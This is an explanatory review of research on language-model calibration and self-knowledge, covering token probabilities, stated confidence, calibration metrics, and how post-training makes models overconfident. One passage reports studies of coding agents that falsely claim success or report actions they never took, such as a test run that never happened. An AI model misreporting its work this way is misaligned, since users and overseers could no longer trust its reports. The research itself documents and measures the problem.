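# Whether language models know the limits of their own knowledge and abilities

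## What does it mean for a language model to know its limits?

A language model is a computer program that produces text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. People give these models questions and tasks, and the models get some right and some wrong. Researchers who ask whether a model knows its limits want to find out whether anything in its output distinguishes its successes from its failures, which is a separate question from how often it succeeds. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence tracks its correctness, that model is much more useful, because users can tell which of its answers are more likely to be wrong.

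A language model knows its limits to the extent that its confidence, however measured, rises and falls with its success. "Know" here implies nothing about inner experience.

Developers publish little about whether their models' confidence matches their correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on this question, though they allow that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include such results.

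### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099, so about two draws in three produce "cat". A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens, each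 conditional on the tokens before it:

$$P(y \text{ given } x) = P(y_1 \text{ given } x) \times P(y_2 \text{ given } x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \text{ given } x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. There is some reason to expect its probabilities to be realistic, since a model does best at this task when they match the frequencies in the text. But a base model only continues text, even when that text is an instruction.

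Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the final answer. Both stages change the token probabilities. Neither type of reward requires those probabilities to match any frequency, so post-training may reduce any realism they had in the base model. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

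An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The model writes a request to open a file or run a test, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. A coding agent may repeat this loop dozens of times before writing a final message to the user.

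### Four things to test

Researchers test a language model's self-knowledge using token probabilities, stated confidence, predictions made before an attempt, or an agent's report after its work. Results for one of these measures do not automatically carry over to the others.

A language model computes token probabilities whenever it generates text, even if nobody asks how confident it is. These are easy to use on a multiple-choice question with lettered options, because the answer is a single token and the probability on "B" is the model's confidence in option B. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the model's probability is spread over all of them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Longer answers also tend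 to get lower probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Researchers often offset this by taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. A deeper difficulty, noted by Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, is that these scores measure how likely a token is to come next, and a likely continuation can be false. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, therefore introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct, and P(IK), the probability it gives to "I know" before any answer is proposed. Researchers who can see a model's internal activations may also train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict a property such as whether the model will answer correctly.

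Stated confidence, which the literature mostly calls verbalized confidence, is a probability that the model writes out when asked, such as "80%". It matters in practice because users and most programs that act on a model's output see only the text. But the model predicts this figure token by token, like any other text, and nothing in the mechanism ties it to the underlying probabilities. Poor results on stated confidence can mean that the model has no usable signal of its own uncertainty, or that it has one but fails to put it into words. Models also show doubt in their behaviour, by hedging or by abstention, which means declining to answer or attempt a task, or saying "I don't know".

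*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes the confidence a model gives before it attempts a task from the confidence it gives once it has an answer. Advance confidence bears on whether to attempt the task at all, which is the decision that matters when failure has serious consequences. It is hard to measure because a model that reasons before it replies can solve a short problem in its hidden chain of thought and give its "advance" estimate after it has found an answer. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero on their single-step tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem on programming tasks by letting the estimating agent read the code before the attempt but not change or run it.

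After the work, an agent usually reports what it did and what now works, without giving a percentage. These claims can be checked against the state of the environment (the files, the database, the web page) or against the agent's own record of its actions. A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows that it is not. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to set up database indexes, saw two tests pass and reported "All tasks complete." But whenever a key was already composite, the code stopped before making sure the indexes existed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying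 this definition does not require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work. An agent that fixes a bug but reports a test run that never happened has overclaimed, even though the job succeeded. If it instead lists its tests truthfully but wrongly concludes that the bug is gone, it has made a false success claim without overclaiming.

### The measures

Agents' reports call for a count of false claims. For everything that comes as a probability, the standard measures need just two numbers per attempt: the confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The simplest measure over $N$ attempts is overconfidence, the average confidence minus the actual success rate:

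$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Calibration is more demanding, because it asks for agreement between confidence and frequency at every level of confidence:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

Claims that a model makes with 70% confidence should come true 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other confidence level. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half, and succeeds on 70% of each. Its average overconfidence is zero because its average confidence is also 70%, but its confidence is off by 20 points at both levels.

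To put a number on this, researchers sort the attempts into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$, holding $n_m$ attempts, they compare the share of successes, $\text{acc}_m$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}_m$. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging, so a few large gaps weigh more than many small ones:

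$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr)^2}$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. A model that gives 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

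Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is unhelpful, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the quantity as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

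$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the confidence on a randomly chosen success and $p^{-}$ is the confidence on a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ordering. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it.

### Three models and ten tasks

Suppose three models each attempt ten tasks and solve four. Model A estimates its chance of success at 80% on every task, and Model B at 40%. Model C estimates 90% on the four tasks it solves and 70% on the six it fails. The last row of the table shows Model C with each estimate lowered by 38 percentage points.

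| Model | Confidence on the 4 successes | Confidence on the 6 failures | Overconfidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 70% | 38 points | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.298 | 1 |
| C, corrected | 52% | 32% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.154 | 1 |

Model C's Brier score, for instance, is found by squaring its four errors of 0.1 and six errors of 0.7, then averaging the squares: $(4 \times 0.01 + 6 \times 0.49)/10 = 0.298$. Its AUROC is 1 because the success has the higher confidence in all 24 possible pairs of one success and one failure.

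Model C is the only one of the three original models whose confidence distinguishes the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, even though it has the worst ECE and a worse Brier score than Model B, whose ECE is perfect. Model C's estimates are too high on average, which a user can correct without changing the model. Subtracting 38 percentage points from each estimate removes this overconfidence and lowers the Brier score to 0.154, well below Model B's. The corrected estimates are still too low for the successes and too high for the failures, so ECE is still 0.38. Stretching the scale so that 52% becomes 100% and 32% becomes 0% would remove the remaining error.

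The same treatment turns Model A into Model B but can't go further. Model B gives the same number for all ten tasks, so any rule for adjusting that number will still give all ten tasks the same number.

Suppose each success earns a dollar and each failure costs one, so a task is worth attempting only if the odds of success are better than even. A user who follows Model A attempts every task and loses two dollars, while a user who follows Model B attempts none and breaks even. Model C also loses the user two dollars unless it is corrected, in which case the user attempts only the four tasks it can solve and gains four dollars.

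Kaddour and colleagues found the same distinction in real data. They asked models to judge whether finished programming patches were correct, then tried a prompt that told the models to look for bugs first. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt improved ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence by almost the same amount on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12), and AUROC did not improve. Statistically rescaling the original estimates, without the new prompt, brought ECE down to 0.01. With Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell twice as far on bad patches as on good ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. That looks like a real gain in discrimination, though with 100 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

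### Why one score can mislead

Calibration matters as well as discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less useful in deployment because it does not show whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. They have a point. Someone deciding whether a 70% chance of success is good enough needs the model to succeed on about 70% of the tasks it gives that number, and a model can order tasks correctly even when its percentages are wrong.

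The outside correction also requires knowing how Model C did on comparable tasks, since that is how someone found the 38 points. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) stress that calibration depends on the particular set of questions as well as the confidence measure. If Model B were given easier tasks, where it solves eight in ten, the same estimates would make it 40 points underconfident. A correction fitted on one kind of work may therefore be wrong for the next. Matta and colleagues also give the general form of the Model B problem, which is that a predictor that always outputs a model's overall accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero but gives no information about any single question.

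The Brier score covers both properties, and a standard decomposition, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, shows how. Write $\bar{y}$ for the overall success rate and group the attempts by the confidence given, with $n_k$ attempts at confidence $p_k$ and a success rate of $a_k$ among them. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

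Reliability is squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in their success rates, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model succeeds, and it is 0.24 for all three models. Model A scores 0.16 − 0 + 0.24, Model B 0 − 0 + 0.24, and Model C 0.298 − 0.24 + 0.24. The uncertainty term also makes it misleading to compare Brier scores across tasks. A model that succeeds 95% of the time and always gives 95% as its confidence has a Brier score under 0.05, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures.

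Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of the contrast between Models B and C. They compared confidence signals from small open models of the Qwen2.5 family on 842 test questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it stayed close to the overall success rate, much as Model B's does. Anyone comparing the two signals by ECE alone would have recommended the less informative one.

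ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins, which varies between papers, so small differences between their results probably mean little. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while Matta and colleagues use twenty bins of equal width for their RMS error. When Ghosh and colleagues used ten bins instead of fifteen, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.037 to 0.033.

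AUROC also has weaknesses. It requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, so someone has to choose a cutoff for free-text answers. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on trivia questions and scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. Token probability looked worse than the other signals they compared when the cutoff for a right answer was below 0.2, but best when it was above 0.8.

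A predictor can also get a high AUROC from the questions alone. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a predictor that sees only how difficult each question is, not the answer. It gets a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. A model could get similar scores by recognizing hard questions, which an outside observer might also do. To show privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's own success that an outside observer of the same question lacks, a study has to compare the model's predictions with that observer's.

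## Do a model's internal probabilities match how often it is right?

A base model's probabilities closely match how often it is right when it gives short answers. Post-training usually weakens this match, and studies conflict on which part of post-training causes this.

### Multiple-choice questions

Much of the early evidence comes from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues. They tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each prompt listed lettered answer options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter.

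On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, answer options were correct about as often as the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities implied. The model was also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that are hard for language models, and across BIG-Bench its calibration on a task was not noticeably related to its accuracy. Calibration was better with lettered options than with BIG-Bench's own format, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Larger models were also better calibrated.

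In MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse, because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Giving the model twenty solved examples didn't help. To answer an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model only has to compare the options, so it can be confident in "George Washington" because the alternatives are Barack Obama and Michael Jackson. To use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge whether each option is right on its own, which is closer to what people mean by knowing.

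### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) tests that kind of judgement. For an open question, the procedure is:

1. Give the model the question and sample an answer.
2. Start a new prompt with the question and that answer, labelled as a proposed answer, and ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
3. Read the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its next token.

When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge ready-made answers, half of them right and half wrong, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder for it to judge, which makes sense because a model's wrong answers are ones that were plausible enough for it to write. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

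Without solved examples, P(True) for a model's own answers was poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. Twenty solved examples largely fixed the calibration but improved discrimination less. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped further. For "Who was the third president of the United States?", the samples might be James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the model then judges whether "James Monroe" is correct. The gain was significant on short-answer tasks such as trivia and arithmetic, and smaller on programming and on mathematics problems with written-out solutions.

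The list probably helps because it shows how the model's answers are spread. Jefferson comes up twice, and the other names suggest that the model is unsure. A researcher can also use that spread without asking the model to judge anything.

### Counting answers by meaning

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and grouped the answers by meaning. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go into one group. For mathematics, they extracted and compared the final answers. For other questions, they used a second language model to group the answers.

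The share of samples in the largest group is the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, its confidence is 70%. Formally, the probability of group $k$ is the sum over all the strings $z$ that belong to it, and confidence is the largest such sum:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{group } k} P(z \text{ given } x), \qquad \text{confidence}(x) = \max_k \pi_x(k)$$

The model counts as right if its largest group of answers matches the reference answer, and calibration then has its usual meaning. Grouping solves the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways. But it measures calibration for the model's most common answer, and a user who sees only one answer doesn't know how common it is.

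There is no obvious reason for a base model to be calibrated in this sense, because pretraining rewards it for predicting exact tokens and doesn't label which strings mean the same thing.

### Why pretraining should remove a mismatch

Nakkiran and colleagues propose as an explanation that a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss too easily. The loss on a question $x$ with reference answer $y$ is $-\ln P(y \text{ given } x)$, so it falls as the model gives the reference answer more probability.

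Take all the questions on which the largest group holds 70% of the probability, and suppose that this group is right on only 60% of them. Now adjust the model on just these questions, multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by 6/7 and that of every other answer by 4/3. The largest group now holds 60%, and the other groups hold 40% between them. Since the reference answer is in the largest group 60% of the time, the average loss changes by

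$$-0.6 \ln\tfrac{6}{7} - 0.4 \ln\tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.092 - 0.115 = -0.023$$

The loss falls even though the model has learned no new facts about the world and has only become less confident by a fixed rule. Pretraining is a long search for changes that lower the loss, so it should find one this simple.

The argument's three links differ in how well they are supported. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove the link between calibration and loss. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when its loss can't be reduced by raising or lowering the largest group's share using a rule that depends only on the size of that share. They also prove an approximate version for nearly calibrated models.

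They assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible and much weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model. An earlier theorem supports a related claim about choosing the best network from a slightly larger class, but nobody has proved the assumption for language models as developers actually train them.

The remaining link is about when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't simply scale down all "Paris" answers at once. It has to change the probability of its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The", and then of each later one. Let $g_i$ be the chance that the finished answer will fall in the largest group, given the question and the text up to and including token $z_i$. The adjusted probability of that token is then

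$$\tilde{P}(z_i) \;\propto\; P(z_i)\,\bigl[\,1 + (r - 1)\,g_i\,\bigr]$$

where $r$ is the factor for the largest group divided by the factor for the rest, or $\frac{6}{7} \div \frac{4}{3} \approx 0.64$ in the example. Tokens that lead towards the largest group lose probability, in proportion to how surely they lead there. A model that can foresee $g_i$ therefore needs very little extra computation to make the adjustment, and the researchers prove this. But that only shows that the adjustment is easy to compute, and whether training would find it remains a conjecture.

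According to the theory, calibration depends on the model being able to predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each kind of answer. It doesn't have to predict which answer is right.

The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, on which the training text is often wrong. Yet the 2022 Anthropic models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they could see lettered options. Choosing among visible options is a different task, so this result doesn't directly contradict the argument, but it suggests that a question's format can matter as much as its subject.

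### Three predictions

The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, and that two things can disrupt this calibration. One is post-training that maximizes a reward or a preference, because it no longer minimizes the prediction loss on which the argument depends. The other is step-by-step reasoning, because a model can't predict its answer to a hard problem until it has worked the problem out.

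Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They prompted the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning.

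Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice questions, though the two studies measure different probabilities.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. The most useful comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained further on example responses, and a version then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) as well. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two, which were trained only to predict text, were much better calibrated.

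Base models were calibrated on math problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident on the same problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin because many individual attempts were wrong. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory predicts only that calibration can fail when models reason, not in which direction.

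The researchers also tested the foresight condition. They trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's eventual answer from the question alone. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on could learn to do this and poorly calibrated where it couldn't, which was mostly in the cases with written reasoning. This is probably the best evidence for the mechanism, since the add-on's performance predicts calibration even though the add-on never needs to see a correct answer. The test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on GSM8K.

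### What post-training does to the probabilities

The problem persists in more recent open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the researchers tested these models with and without this format. The table gives the expected calibration error of the probabilities on the answer letters.

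| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. The chat format added only another 0.03, so most of the increase in error comes from the training rather than the prompt format.

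The average calibration error of P(True) also rose, from about 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the post-trained models with the chat format. Part of the reason is that the chat format marks whose answer the model is judging. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that their models had no explicit way to distinguish their own words from someone else's. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answer once as the assistant's and once as the user's, P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher for the assistant's. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the calibration error by about 0.10.

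*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined token probabilities in up to 20 open models from five developers. Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on a single answer letter for almost every question, though Mistral's models were an exception. P(True), which also depends on token probabilities, was often near 100% whether or not the answer was right.

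### Which stage does the damage?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attributed worse calibration to instruction tuning, which is training on example responses. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on two sets of examples. Calibration generally got worse, and more passes through the data worsened it further. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 fairly uniform machine-written examples, did more harm than a more varied set from volunteers. Later reinforcement learning caused no significant further harm.

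The reinforcement learning test is only weak evidence against the Mistral result, because it started from a model that the Alpaca examples had already made overconfident. It also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the same study, LoRA nearly stopped calibration from worsening during instruction tuning, so there was little reason to expect reinforcement learning with LoRA to do much damage.

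The loss argument is also consistent with harm from instruction tuning, because it concerns loss on new text. Developers usually stop pretraining before that loss starts to rise, but several passes through a small, uniform dataset can keep lowering the loss on the training examples while the loss on other text rises. This would explain why repetition and uniformity both made calibration worse, though Zhu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

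Better evidence comes from models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 22,267 factual questions across the stages of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. The stages were training on example responses, DPO, and reinforcement learning with automatic answer checks. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

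| Stage | Right, at 95% or more | Wrong, at 95% or more | Share of these answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% | 4% |
| After example responses | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with such confidence. The base model met that standard, but every later stage moved further from it, and the largest single step came from the example responses. The direction of this trend is more believable than its size, because the paper's tables disagree. For the same base model and questions, one table implies 1,406 correct answers at this level of confidence and another implies 6,690.

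*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which Qwen3-4B was trained on identical data in three ways. Training on the correct answers as examples gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO both made calibration worse. This supports the view that the training objective affects calibration. But the DPO set-up was artificial. For trivia and mathematics, the rejected response in each pair was an empty string, so the model learned to prefer the reference answer to silence rather than to a plausible wrong answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes models too confident in wrong answers.

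These results suggest that more than one stage of training can harm calibration. Training on rewards or preferences fairly reliably pushes probabilities towards the extremes. Training on examples can preserve calibration, restore it or seriously harm it. The effect appears to depend on how varied the examples are, how often the model sees them and how closely they resemble the test questions.

### Correcting the probabilities with temperature

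If post-training only exaggerates a model's probabilities, someone with access to them can tone them down. Raising the temperature $T$ does this. Each option's probability $p_i$ becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 71%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's top choice and its accuracy don't change.

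Kadavath and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model looked badly miscalibrated at first, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They treated this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

Later results were less encouraging. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted one temperature to Llama-2-7b-Chat, which lowered its calibration error on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They then trained a small extra layer to choose a separate temperature for each token, which lowered the error to 0.125. For Qwen-7b-Chat, one temperature lowered the error from 0.141 to 0.093, and the adaptive method lowered it to 0.050.

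The way they fitted the temperature probably explains some of the difference from 2022. They used general instruction data, where few tokens carry the answer to a question, so a temperature that suits the average token may be wrong for those few. Still, the gain from varying the temperature suggests that post-training had distorted some predictions much more than others.

Confidences that cluster near 100% can still differ in ways that a temperature adjustment makes visible. On a two-option question, 99% and 99.99% look almost identical on a chart, but a temperature of 2.5 turns them into 86% and 98%. Müller and colleagues argue that temperature can't help once a model puts nearly everything on one option, because the information is gone. That is true of a model like Model B, which gives the same confidence every time, but clustering near 100% isn't enough to show it. AUROC measures discrimination,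 which here means whether the small differences still track correctness. Their study reports AUROC but doesn't use it as a criterion.

### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes out a chain of thought, researchers can read a probability before the reasoning and another after it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that the two can give very different results. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, confidence before the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the model would solve the problem. Its confidence after the reasoning was more useful than that of models trained by the other methods compared, and could be used to pick out reliable solutions.

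This may explain an apparent conflict over Qwen3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured its probabilities when it had to answer immediately and found them much worse calibrated than the base model's. Müller and colleagues let Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reason first and found them calibrated as well as the base models or better. Both models considered several options in their reasoning, and their final probabilities stayed spread out. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their probabilities became concentrated on it. The pattern was more closely related to the developer than to the model's size or design. This suggests differences in training, but the developers don't disclose enough about their methods for anyone to check.

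Findings on agreement among a model's answers are harder to reconcile. Müller and colleagues sampled ten long, reasoned responses per prompt from post-trained models and found that agreement was well calibrated on questions ranging from school science to graduate-level physics. Nakkiran and colleagues had found that both post-training and written reasoning could break this kind of calibration.

Their theory allows for such a result, since it predicts calibration under certain conditions but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. The methods also differ. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the model to judge each option separately, so they compared confidence with accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts rather than open answers. They mainly report the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. If a model's accuracy rises steadily with its confidence, this correlation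 can be close to 1 even if the model is underconfident throughout, as Nakkiran's models were on GSM8K. Müller and colleagues also show calibration plots, so the choice of measure probably explains only part of the disagreement.

Checking whether a model's answers agree takes more compute, because each extra sample requires running the model again. The check also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. When Huang and colleagues resampled confident wrong answers from post-trained models at a temperature of 0.7, they got the same wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

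## Can a model say in words how sure it is?

Post-trained models will state their confidence as a percentage when asked, and the number is usually somewhat higher when they are right than when they are wrong. But it tends to be too high on hard questions, and many models use only a few values near the top of the scale.

### Asking for a number

Researchers often ask for a model's confidence in the same prompt as the question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for an answer from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked for a probability on every option and rescaled the numbers when they didn't add up to 1. Researchers can also ask in a second message, after the model has answered, or offer words instead of numbers. Sanz-Guerrero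 and colleagues gave models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and scored the phrases in equal steps from 0 to 1.

The only easy way to get a confidence estimate from many closed models is to ask for one, because developers keep the weights private and often hide the token probabilities too. Michael and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, but could not get usable probabilities for OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models.

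Even when a model's probabilities are visible, they can be hard to use if the model reasons before answering. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the next answer token will very likely be "C", even if the reasoning was weak. Some models keep their final probabilities spread out, as Müller and colleagues found with Qwen3, but a new model may not.

Researchers differ in how they handle replies that contain no usable number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" and kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut their set of logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If the excluded puzzles were the harder ones, their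 results probably understate overconfidence.

### The first results

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that post-trained models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. This fits with post-training's tendency to make token probabilities overconfident. When a model gives an answer a token probability of 99.9%, its written "90%" can easily be closer to the truth.

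*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the confidence levels that models stated were generally too high. Most fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of 5. The researchers suggested that models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence.

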